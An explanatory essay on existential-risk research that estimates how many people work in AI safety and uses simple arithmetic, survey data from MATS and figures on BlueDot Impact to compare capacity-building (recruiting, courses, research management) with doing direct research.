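# Raising the output of existential-risk researchers, and how it compares with direct work

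## What is existential-risk research, and what counts as its output?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second part of the definition covers disasters that people would survive, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a worldwide dictatorship that lasts indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. A broader term, global catastrophic risk, followed in 2008 and covers events that would kill a significant fraction of humanity or gravely harm well-being worldwide. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on both and treats existential risk as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk. Researchers often study the two together because nobody can say in advance whether a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would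 cause an existential catastrophe or a lesser one.

AI safety has the most papers in this literature. Its researchers try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. They work in AI companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and many work on policy. Biosecurity researchers study how to prevent or contain pandemics, including deliberate ones. Research on nuclear war is much older than the term "existential risk" and has its own community, which includes climate modellers who simulate how a nuclear winter would affect harvests. A few institutes study catastrophe in general, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED),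 which plans for food supply after a global shock.

### How many people work on it

AI safety seems to be the only area of existential-risk research with a published headcount. People usually cite *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, which puts the number of people working full time on reducing AI risk at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. The guide took these numbers from earlier estimates by Benjamin Todd and Stephen McAleese, so it is not an independent check on them.

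*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people do technical AI safety work and 500 work in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. For the 2025 estimate, McAleese searched for organisations that contribute to AI safety, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents each had working on it. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) put the number working directly on the problem at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. The other estimates are probably about as uncertain.

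One reader objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. The list therefore omits academics who work almost entirely on AI safety but belong to no such organisation, and the same reader suspected that it also missed Chinese research institutes. The list overcounts in other places. It includes Apart Research twice, and it counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where one reader who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

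The field's growth rate is less certain than its size. The two snapshots imply growth of about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, though some of that may only reflect a longer list of organisations. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to technical staff numbers since 2010 and got 21% a year. This probably understates the growth, because the dataset has only one staff figure for each organisation and applies it from the founding year onwards. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. The staff figures for technical organisations founded by 2017 add up to 110 people for that year, whereas 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at a few dozen.

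A full count for 2026 does not seem to exist. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson obtained a partial one, published in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Of these, 119 were at Anthropic, where McAleese had counted 40 technical researchers the year before. Hiring explains some of the gap, but Glass.ai's broader definition probably explains more, because it also included people who protect users' mental health, participants in bug-bounty schemes and fellows on temporary contracts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the figures were too low but declined to supply their own.

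Any such count will soon be out of date. AI safety research fellowships are paid, fixed-term programmes in which newcomers do research or policy work, usually under a mentor. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete one in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That is nearly twice the 2025 headcount, although nobody knows yet how many will stay in the field.

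### Direct work, capacity-building and the factors of output

Direct work is technical research or policy work aimed at reducing the risk itself. Testing whether an AI model deceives its operators is direct work, and so is drafting a rule on who may order synthetic DNA. Capacity-building, which many people call field-building, supports direct work. It includes talent-building, which means recruiting, training and placing people who will do direct work, as well as providing tools, workplaces, events and funding. Some of it helps people already doing the research, for instance through management, coaching or assistants.

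Even an accurate count of people in AI safety would not be a count of researchers, because the headcounts also include people at organizations that support research. McAleese's technical list includes 20 people at MATS, which runs a research fellowship, and 28 at Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which provide shared workspace. The policy list includes 15 at Open Philanthropy, a funder.

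To see what each kind of help does, it is useful to split the output of a research field into factors:

*output = people × hours per person × work per hour × quality × relevance*

Quality here means whether the results are correct and whether others can build on them. Relevance means how much the question bears on the risk, and whether someone else would have answered it anyway. Some attempts to value training programmes combine weights like these into one unit, the quality-adjusted research year.

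| Kind of help | Factor it mainly raises | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Courses, fellowships, career advice | People | Brings newcomers in and helps them find jobs |
| Grants, operations staff | Hours per person | Lets researchers work full time and hand over administration |
| Research management, coaching, software and AI tools | Work per hour | Clears obstacles and speeds up routine steps |
| Mentoring, peer review | Quality | Catches errors and teaches judgement |
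| Coordination through conferences, shared agendas and surveys of the field | Relevance | Steers effort to open questions and reduces duplication |

Because the factors multiply, 10% more people who each get 10% more done per hour produce 21% more work. A failure in one factor also wastes the others. Ord, a philosopher writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines someone who spends a productive decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that a different risk mattered more or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. He therefore treats "course setting", finding out which problems deserve attention, as a separate kind of labour, alongside self-improvement (lasting gains in skill or organisation) and growth (bringing in more people or money).

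The formula is a simplification, mainly because the factors affect one another. New people need mentors, who then have less time for research. Fast recruitment can lower average quality. A team with a tool that doubles its coding speed may favour questions that suit the tool. An estimate based on a single factor will miss effects like these.

### What counting papers shows, and what it misses

Researchers can be counted, and their hours roughly estimated, but assessing the quality and relevance of their work requires judgement. The intended result, a lower chance of catastrophe, cannot be observed. A century without extinction looks the same whether research prevented the disaster or the danger was small from the start. There is also no agreed probability to measure progress against, and Jehn and colleagues cite critics who found that the field often relies on the weaker of the available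 methods for estimating such probabilities.

Papers are the obvious substitute, and the review by Jehn and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to count them. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They linked these by bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as similar if their reference lists overlap. A shared reference counts for less the more often other papers cite it, so citing the same famous book does little to link two papers. Software sorted the linked documents into clusters, and the reviewers removed those on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" to an industry or a single patient. This left ten clusters containing 1,105 documents.

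The count is useful to anyone deciding where to recruit or which risks lack researchers. Output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and around a quarter of each year's publications concern AI. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of the output, and about three quarters of authors are men. A small group writes most of the papers in two of the clusters, on the foundations of the field and on food security.

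Counting papers can mislead, as the figures for 2020 show. The number of existential-risk documents fell that year, while scientific publishing as a whole showed no such dip. Papers on pandemics increased, but every other cluster shrank or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 drew researchers away from their usual subjects, some of them into work outside academia. People who dropped a philosophical article to help with a live pandemic may well have done more good than usual, even though the count of papers fell.

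The gaps in the data are larger still. Nuclear war has no cluster, despite decades of research, because most specialists on it never use either search term. The search tends to miss technical papers for a similar reason. It missed the lead author's own study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war because the study does not mention global catastrophic or existential risk. Much technical AI safety work appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier survey which found that only a small fraction of such research had gone through traditional academic channels. This dataset would therefore show little output from a training programme whose graduates publish on forums, compared with one whose graduates write for journals.

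Citations help only a little in judging who has contributed most. The most prolific authors in the review are Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, while the most prominent works, by citations and the catalogue's relevance score, are by Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković. The two measures overlap but rank contributors differently, and neither measures whether the ideas were right. Counts of what AI companies publish have a similar problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which measures the safety share of company research, carries a notice that the measurement is accurate but its connection to the thing of interest is dubious, and about the same caution is warranted for most indicators in this area.

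Policy work leaves even less that others can cite. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led the research organisation RAND to produce a national assessment of such risks. Other scholars can cite the assessment, but not the conversations and drafts that got the Act passed. A count of papers or laws would miss the effect of SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety that never became law. 80,000 Hours believes the bill set off a wide public debate and was probably the first contact that many policymakers had with AI governance.

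Averages can also mislead, because a few people may produce most of the value. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, with top performers far more productive than their peers, and reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only a small fraction have what the employer wants. This is evidence about employers' judgements more than about research output, though it is one reason training programmes select so strictly. If one researcher in fifty produces half of a field's value, a fellowship of 30 people drawn at random from that field is more likely than not to include no such researcher, so two equally good programmes could have very different records. Evaluators mostly rely on what they can observe, which is how many participants found jobs, published papers or said the programme helped them.

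### The choice

Someone with a year to work on existential risk can spend it on direct work, such as running experiments, modelling disasters or writing policy. They could instead spend it on capacity-building, such as managing researchers, teaching a course, building a tool or organising a conference. Many jobs allow some of each. An academic can publish and still train dozens of students, and a fellowship manager with a research background may keep a small project going. But most of a person's working hours go to one or the other. Capacity-building reduces risk only if it leads other people to do direct work or to do it better. It also takes the place of any research or policy work the person would have done that year.

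## When does helping other researchers beat doing the research yourself?

The usual argument for helping others is that it multiplies a researcher's contribution. If she brings in a friend who is as good as she is, the field gets two careers instead of one. Wage (2012) made an early version of this argument in *The haste consideration*, written for readers in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

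Wage compared two possible lives. In one, a person does nothing altruistic for two years and then spends the rest of her life improving the world. In the other, she spends those two years persuading someone else to devote their life to improving the world, and then stops. Wage assumed that the recruit would be at least as effective as she is and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, so the second life does at least as much good as the first. He concluded that the next two years could plausibly matter more than all the years after them. Some readers objected that the person in the first life might go on to recruit ten others. Wage replied that, under his assumption, the recruit in the second life would then do something at least as good.

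The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Wage thought most people could find and persuade an equal in under two years if they were strategic, but he gave no evidence for that.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) applies the argument to AI safety. Bergal makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, so she is arguing for the kind of work she funds. In her version of the argument, someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life nearly doubles her own lifetime impact. Bergal says this depends on how good the helper's own direct work would have been and how easily the helper can persuade people as talented as herself. Her evidence, mostly surveys of what influenced people's careers, bears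 on the second premise. She says she has only intuitions, and no rigorous method, for the overall comparison with direct work.

"Nearly doubles" is a modest claim beside some of the multipliers people quote, mostly because the two are calculated differently. If a researcher with a 40-year career spends one year recruiting a friend, who then works for 39 years, together they do 78 years of research instead of 40, which is 1.95 times as much. A multiplier, in the strict sense, is the direct work that an hour of helping causes, divided by the direct work the helper would have done in that hour. The year of recruiting caused 39 years of research and replaced one, so its multiplier is 39. A large multiplier therefore means little for a whole career unless the helper can keep achieving it.

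### Helping people already in the field

The simplest case involves no recruiting. Suppose someone gives up a research post to manage *N* researchers, and raises the output of each by a fraction *g*. Every year she adds *N × g* research years and forgoes one of her own. If she is as good a researcher as the people she manages, helping wins when

*N × g > 1*

A manager who helps 15 researchers must raise their output by one fifteenth, or about 6.7%, to match the one research year a year she would have added by doing research herself. A gain of 10% adds 1.5 research years a year, while a gain of 2.5% adds only 0.375. Few researchers could tell from experience alone whether a manager had made them 10% more productive or 2.5%, so their gratitude is weak evidence that she added more than she would have through her own research.

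Bergal's first premise changes the right-hand side of the condition. If a year of the helper's own research is worth *h* times a year of research by one of the people she supports, helping is better when *N × g > h*. With 15 colleagues, a helper who is twice as good a researcher as they are must raise their output by more than 13.3%, while one who is half as good must raise it by more than 3.3%. A capable organiser who does mediocre research should therefore probably help even when the gains are small.

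Receiving help also takes up researchers' time. If each of the 15 researchers spends one hour of a 40-hour week in meetings with the manager, they lose 2.5% of their hours. If they then get 10% more done per hour, their total output rises by 7.25%, or about 1.09 research years across the group, which is barely above break-even. If they get only 2.5% more done per hour, the time lost to meetings cancels the benefit.

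### Bringing in new people

Recruiting has more terms. Let *R* be the number of people a helper reaches, *Δp* the average change in each one's probability of joining the field, *q* their quality relative to researchers already in it, and *Y* the years they stay. If the helper spends *T* years on this, and *h* is again the value of her own research year, recruiting wins when

*R × Δp × q × Y > T × h*

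Suppose an organiser spends a year teaching 100 students and raises each one's chance of joining the field by one percentage point. Those who join are 80% as productive as she is and stay ten years. Her one year of teaching then produces the equivalent of 8 years of her own research. If they stay only two years, it produces 1.6. If the course also raises the chance by only half a percentage point, it produces 0.8, less than the year she spent. Half a percentage point among 100 students is half an extra researcher on average, which nobody could detect by watching one class, so the effect needed to break even can easily be too small for an organiser to observe.

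Wage's example is a generous application of the formula, because the recruit's probability goes from zero to one and the whole career counts. Many real cases resemble that of Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving. He told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had jump-started his career, but that he would probably have found his way into the field regardless. For someone like that, *Y* is only the time saved. If two years of recruiting bring one equally able person into the field six months early, the recruiter has given up two years of research to gain six months of it.

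The formula also has to subtract the useful work the recruit gives up, which Wage set to zero. One reader of Bergal's post asked why people with a decade of experience in feeding the homeless or in public health should move to AI safety at all, and said they had met dozens who felt pressured to. Another replied that two doctors with public-health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk. The subtraction is negligible if the recruiter draws on talented people who are idle, but it could be large if the recruits come from biosecurity labs.

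Nine years after Wage's post, Ryan Carey argued in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that almost nobody in effective altruism still believed Wage's argument. Carey read its claim about urgency as depending on exponential growth, but the movement's growth had dropped from above 50% a year around 2010 to around 10% in 2018–2020. If a movement eventually reaches everyone open to its ideas, recruiting earlier brings that point forward but doesn't double everything that follows. Carey also found that his best recruits were close friends from school and a local group, and that his later efforts had achieved less than his own direct work. His very rough sense was that the right amount of recruiting was about one full-time month for some students and a year for others.

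Carey's remaining objection was that recruits do not change their minds when the recruiter does. A commenter asked him to suppose that a year of recruiting yields two years of work on cause P, that the recruiter later decides cause Q is ten times as important, and that only a quarter of the recruits' effort moves to Q with her. Those six months of work on Q are worth five years on P, or five times as much as the year of direct work on P she could have done instead. Recruiting would break even if only 5% of the effort moved, even if the work that stayed on P were worthless. Carey accepted that this had changed his model a lot, but still thought recruits change their views so little that recruiting is a poor way to hedge against being wrong. The commenter's arithmetic seems right, but neither of them had data on how many recruits actually follow.

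### Average and marginal effects

Carey's experience with his friends shows diminishing returns, which published multipliers tend to hide. Suppose a training programme with *s* staff adds 10√*s* research years each year. With 25 staff it adds 50, an average of two per person, which makes a job there look twice as good as a research job. But a 26th employee would raise the total to 50.99, adding slightly less than the one research year she would contribute by doing research herself. For any square-root function, the marginal effect is about half the average, and the gap is wider for functions that flatten faster.

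Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, expects such curves among organisations that promote a cause or raise money for it, because they usually run several activities of unequal value and extra money goes to those that had seemed least worthwhile. His example was Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It claimed to have raised $104 for each dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah said he would not be surprised if the next dollar raised less than a dollar on those pessimistic assumptions. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours disagreed, citing his earlier article on returns in small organisations, and Shah conceded that potential economies of scale were much greater than diminishing returns. A website or a curriculum costs about the same for 100 students as for 1,000. Returns may well increase while a programme is young, so a newcomer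 needs to know roughly where on the curve the programme is now.

Diminishing returns in the research field itself matter much less to this choice. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the next researcher in a field of 1,100 adds only half as much as the average researcher, whether that person is the one deciding or somebody she recruits. Ten recruits would add 9.98 times as much as one. Diminishing returns would matter more to a funder hoping to add 1,000 people, who together would add only about 840 times as much as the first.

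If the first hours of helping are the most productive, splitting time between helping and research should beat doing only one. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, made roughly this point to Bergal. He agreed that people undervalue capacity-building, but stressed that it complements research and that researchers should give more of their own time to it. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, saw Redwood and MATS as two approaches to getting more technical safety research done. He thought it was very unclear which had worked better, but that MATS was at the very least competitive.

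### Who gets the credit for a career

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS. He also credited personal grants, encouragement from people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Apollo's first donors. Each of these contributors could reasonably claim full credit for Apollo, but adding up their claims would count Apollo several times.

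Shah uses invented figures to show how this can mislead. Five organisations each spend $1,000 on Alice, and each correctly concludes that she would not have changed her plans without its spending. The change is worth $2,000, so each organisation reports a return of two to one, yet together they have spent $5,000 to get $2,000. Shah suspected that real cases come out better than break-even, though worse than each organisation believes.

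These organisations are using counterfactual credit, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers a rule from game theory that divides the credit among the parties. A party's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when that party joins, taken over every order in which the parties could have joined. The shares always sum to the total. Suppose a funder, a course, a mentor and an employer were all indispensable to a career of 20 research years. Counterfactual credit gives each of them 20 years, which adds up to an impossible 80, while Shapley values give them 5 each (or 4, if the researcher also gets a share). Counterfactual credit can also be too low. If either of two courses would have been enough to produce the career, neither made a difference and both get zero, whereas Shapley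 values give them 10 years each.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the counterfactual measure of impact. It argues that each necessary party did make the whole difference, and that the mistake is to add their impacts together, since each answers a separate question. In the discussion beneath it, a reader objected that two donors with $1,000 each might be able to fund either one joint project that yields 15 units of good or two separate projects that yield 10 each. Each donor's counterfactual credit would be 15 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so the measure favors the joint project even though separate projects would yield 20 units in total. The author replied that a donor who calculated her impact correctly would see the gain from coordinating with the other, and that shared credit can go wrong too. Suppose an action costs $2 and makes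 the difference to whether a project worth $1 billion succeeds, but so many others have contributed that the actor's share would be a billionth. A person who counted only her share would see a benefit of $1 and decline to act, and the $1 billion would be lost.

Both examples are sound, but they fit different decisions. Someone choosing a job takes most of what others do as given and should ask what would change if she took the job. Coefficient Giving, a funder, supports MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and 80,000 Hours, and one person may pass through all four. It should count the resulting career once and compare it with everything it spent along the way. Todd replied to Shah that credit can legitimately sum to more than 100%, and asked for a detailed case that the problem was real and not just possible. Shah answered that everyone's individual calculations can come out positive while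 the total is negative, which is true but shows only that the loss is possible.

### Helpers who recruit helpers

In 2015 Peter Hurford gave the name "meta trap" to several worries about work that promotes a movement instead of doing what the movement is for. One is that helpers could keep recruiting people who recruit more helpers, and nobody would do the research.

A small model shows why recruiting first is tempting. Imagine a group with ten years to work, whose membership grows by 50% in each year that everyone recruits and stays level when everyone does research. If the members do research from the start, they produce ten research years per founder. If they recruit for seven or eight years first, they produce about 51. If they recruit for all ten, they produce nothing. But if recruiting adds only 10% a year, even one year of it lowers the total from 10 to 9.9, so the group should do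 research from the start. Carey reported these two growth rates for effective altruism about a decade apart, but the comparison is loose because the real movement grew while most members were doing other things. A group that keeps recruiting out of habit after growth has slowed would fall into Hurford's trap unintentionally.

Shah, who organised local groups himself and wanted more money for this kind of work, did not expect a complete collapse into self-promotion. Every chain of helpers he knew of ended in some direct work, and an organisation would have to change direction drastically to break it. He worried more about long chains, because each link can fail and each organisation may overstate its effect. If four organisations in a chain each do so by 20%, the one at the top will overstate its own effect by a factor of about two. A commenter added that direct work teaches a community more.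 After ten years, the community might rather have a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer than three people who had spent the decade on outreach.

AI safety in 2026 doesn't seem to consist mostly of people recruiting others. Kairos runs a fellowship to help people build university AI safety groups, and 80,000 Hours reports that most participants have gone into research instead. Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 people to complete non-research fellowships this year, compared with about 2,000 in research fellowships. These organisations would like more colleagues, which may bias their reports, but the reports describe what people did or are enrolled to do.

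### The BlueDot Impact example

80,000 Hours illustrates the multiplier with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has in effect produced nearly 100 careers. With a team of seven, that is about 14 careers per staff member.

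The 10% is an assumption, and it can be read two ways. If the courses raised everyone's chance of joining by a tenth of what it was, about 91 of the 1,000 joined because of BlueDot. If they raised it by ten percentage points for all 7,000 students, 700 did. 80,000 Hours evidently means something close to the first, more cautious reading. It acknowledges that its estimate leaves out future graduates, graduates who will find jobs later or leave the field, and the work of course facilitators who are not on the staff.

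The figure of 1,000 graduates is odder than the 10%. The same guide puts the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025, so either BlueDot has taught nearly everyone in AI safety or the two numbers measure different things. BlueDot launched its first AI safety course in 2022, and McAleese's count rose by about 700 people between 2022 and 2025. Even if all 700 were graduates, the other 300 or so would have to be people who were already in the field, who replaced others, who were hired since the 2025 count, or whom McAleese did not count.

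Different definitions probably explain most of the discrepancy. BlueDot Impact writes on its website that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well, and a thousand graduates would be a third of a field of 3,000. In a notice on a jobs board, it describes its 7,000 students as trained in "AI safety, governance and biosecurity" and says that hundreds of graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Glass.ai found only 373 safety staff at four large AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of these graduates may well hold other jobs there.

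This affects the estimate in two ways. A graduate who already worked in AI safety when she took the course did not join because of it, so the estimate should give the course no credit for her career. And the more of the field BlueDot has taught, the weaker the evidence that the course brought in any given researcher who took it, because people already entering the field would take it routinely.

Still, the conclusion holds under quite pessimistic assumptions. Seven staff for five years would be 35 staff-years. BlueDot Impact now lists 20 staff and over 10,000 students, so the guide's figures are out of date. Twenty staff for five years would be 100 staff-years, which is almost certainly too high for an organisation that began as reading groups in 2021. The table shows how long each career would have to last for BlueDot's staff to match the research they could have done themselves, if graduates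 and staff are equally good researchers.

| Share of 1,000 careers that BlueDot caused | Careers caused | Break-even length, 35 staff-years | Break-even length, 100 staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 4 months | 1 year |
| 3% | 30 | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 10 | 3.5 years | 10 years |

At 10% the courses come out well ahead of direct research, and they would still be ahead if only half of the 1,000 were really in AI safety. At 1% the answer depends on how long people stay. The table leaves out the facilitators' time and the money, and it gives an average over BlueDot's first five years. BlueDot plans to add 30 jobs within a year, bringing its staff to 50, and someone weighing one of those jobs against a research post needs to know how many more people would enter the field because of that hire.

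## Do management, coaching and shared workplaces make researchers more productive?

Research management aims to get more out of people who are already doing research, whereas courses such as BlueDot Impact's bring new people into the field. A research manager meets researchers regularly, finds out what is holding them up, helps them plan and reports to their mentor. The best evidence on whether this works comes from MATS, an AI safety fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. Nearly all of this evidence consists of fellows' and mentors' answers to questions from MATS.

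### How research management works at MATS

Until 2023 MATS offered its fellows optional coaching. Coaches helped with planning, time management, motivation and communication. They did not normally speak to the fellow's mentor, because mentors judge whether a fellow should continue in the programme, which gives a fellow who is stuck a reason to hide it from them. But this also kept useful information from mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could also have different coaches, and then neither coach would notice that both fellows had the same problem.

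In autumn 2023 MATS tried an alternative with one mentor, Ethan Perez. A member of staff held a compulsory weekly meeting with each of Perez's fellows and asked four questions:

- How is your project going?
- What are your main bottlenecks?
- Has anything changed in your use of computing power, or your need for it?
- Do you have any feedback for Perez this week?

The manager condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez said the notes provided almost all of the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS made research management its main form of support that winter.

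The report matters because mentors have little time. According to *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months*, by a research manager at MATS, a fellow and a mentor meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research. The manager deals with everything else, from job applications to quarrels and poor sleep. (On its *Summer 2025* page for fellows, MATS promised at least an hour a week with the mentor.) One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after hearing through the manager that fellows wanted them. Another left the structure of a fellow's reports to the manager and focused on the content.

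Cameron Holmes, who managed fellows in London in 2025, describes in *About my Job* meeting each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spending about another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, helping with grant applications and writing notes for the mentor. At that rate, 15 fellows would take 22.5 hours of a manager's week. Holmes spent less than half the week on this work because the job also included supervising other managers, running events and finding office space.

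Holmes removes anything sensitive from the notes before a mentor sees them, which keeps some of the privacy of the old coaching. A reader of *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Drew, Gil, Smith and colleagues, suggested another compromise, in which MATS could tell mentors what share of fellows have a problem such as depression, but not which fellows have it.

### The winter 2023–24 survey

Sixty-three fellows took part in the ten-week programme that winter. Of the 56 who answered the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. MATS asked fellows and mentors by what percentage research management had changed the amount they accomplished, how many extra productive hours it had given them, and how large a grant they would have wanted instead.

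| Answer | Fellows, median | Fellows, mean | Mentors, median | Mentors, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in amount accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Extra productive hours in ten weeks | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Grant of equal value | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Ten full-time weeks are about 400 hours, so 10 extra hours is a gain of 2.5%, a quarter of what the median fellow reported in the first row. The mean gain of 21 hours is about 5%, compared with 14% in the first row.

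MATS regarded the two questions as functionally similar, but fellows may have read them differently. A fellow whose manager talks her out of a pointless experiment gets more done without working longer. Some fellows may also have counted only hours of concentrated research as productive. If they had 20 of those a week, 10 extra hours would be a 5% gain, and the two answers would match only if they had 10 a week. Fellows may also have simply written 10% because they thought something helped a bit.

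The reported gains in hours could also be too high, because fellows were not asked to subtract the time they spent in meetings with the manager. At 30 minutes a week, those meetings would take 5 hours over the programme, or half the median gain.

The discrepancy may be smaller for mentors. The median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with that fellow, so a mentor with three fellows would spend about 60 hours over ten weeks. Four hours is nearly 7% of that time, though only 1% of the mentor's total working time.

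Whether the job is worth doing depends on which answer is right, because a manager who is as good a researcher as each of her 15 fellows must raise their output by an average of about 6.7% to make up for the research she gives up.

A fuller estimate would include the mentors and use means instead of medians, since the total gain matters and a few fellows gained far more than the rest. Fifteen fellows who gain 21 hours each gain 315 hours in total. They would have about five mentors, who gain 8.9 hours each. If a mentor's hour is worth four times a fellow's, the mentors add the equivalent of 178 fellow hours. The total is then 493 hours, more than the 400 the manager gave up. With medians it is only 230. The factor of four comes from the same survey, where among people who reported extra hours, mentors valued each hour at $690 on average and fellows at $160, though this may only reflect mentors'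 higher pay.

All of this assumes the self-reports are accurate. MATS had no control group, so the fellows could only guess how much they would have done without a manager.

The previous cohort is the closest thing to a comparison group. In summer 2023, when coaching was optional, fellows who used it reported a median gain of 8 productive hours in eight weeks. The winter median was 10 hours in ten weeks, so both medians come to about one hour a week. Both groups also gave the service they had used an average of 7.9 out of 10 when MATS asked whether they would recommend it.

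The change may still have been an improvement. Judging by the summer totals, only about 30 of 60 fellows answered as users of coaching, and these were presumably the people who expected it to help, whereas the winter figures cover nearly everyone who completed the survey. Mentors probably gained most, because the old coaches had not normally reported to them.

Mentors would have given fellows some of this help anyway. All the mentors who answered thought they could have done some of what the managers did, and 43% thought they probably or almost certainly would have found the time. But only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in and done better.

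Fellows also differed in how much they needed a manager. One experienced researcher, working alone, thought the meetings were mostly not a great use of time. Another credited a manager with resolving serious conflicts in the group. In Holmes's experience, managers do not always need to understand the research deeply, because asking about priorities and uncertainties often helps. Still, 40% of mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager would do the job better with more research experience. Holmes also warns that a lot of support and too little criticism early in a project can leave a fellow running uninformative experiments. The manager would then have increased the amount of work but lowered its value.

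### What MATS has measured since

Many fellows stay for an extension after the main programme, and 36 did so between April and July 2024. They found research management more helpful than in the first ten weeks, partly because their mentors were less involved by then. This finding comes from surveys and interviews with fewer than 20 people each, and MATS gave no new estimate of hours gained.

It does not seem to have published one for later cohorts either. *Applying to MATS* (2026) gives an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for the latest programme as a whole. Every fellow now works with the research management team, so there are no unmanaged fellows for comparison.

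MATS also surveyed 123 of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. When they explained how the fellowship had helped them, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Only 13 mentioned one-to-one support from MATS staff. The survey was voluntary, and mostly engaged and successful alumni responded. The count of 13 may understate what managers did, since a manager who helps a fellow finish a paper has improved the fellow's CV.

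Not all managers consider the weekly meetings their most valuable work. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by the manager who also wrote the advice for new managers, ranks shaping how MATS grows above coaching fellows. Holmes enjoyed the meetings more than internal projects but thought some of those projects could have more impact.

Growth also adds a layer of staff. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* job description, the role starts with leading three or four research managers. If four managers have 15 fellows each and the senior manager has none, there are 12 fellows per staff member, and the gain needed to break even rises from 6.7% to 8.3%.

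MATS is probably too small to run a good randomised trial of management quickly. Suppose the standard deviation of fellows' output is half the average, which is likely an underestimate for research. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gain at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 390 fellows with a manager and 390 without, or six to seven cohorts of about 120 fellows each. The problem is common in the study of science. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), which describes a large field experiment, notes that most earlier trials had small samples or covered narrow domains.

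### Coaching, assistants and grants that buy time

Coaching helps some researchers much more than others. In the summer 2023 survey, the median user valued it at $750 and the mean was $3,705. One fellow valued it at $40,000, confirmed that this was not a typo, and said it had helped them prioritise, choose a project and understand the field. With about 30 respondents, that answer alone accounts for roughly a third of the mean.

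The reported benefits of the community manager, who helps fellows with personal conflicts and mental health, were even more uneven. In summer 2023, the median fellow reported no extra productive hours from this service, while the cohort reported 202 in total. If two or three people get most of the benefit, the next cohort's average could easily be much higher or lower by chance.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in Berkeley, ran workshops on planning, habits and reasoning that many people in AI safety attended. Its main follow-up study compared attendees' questionnaire answers before a workshop with their answers about a year later. The questions were mostly about well-being and how effectively people thought they ran their lives, and the study did not measure research output. It also had no comparison group, which matters because people often sign up for such workshops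 when they are dissatisfied with how things are going, and many would have felt better a year later anyway.

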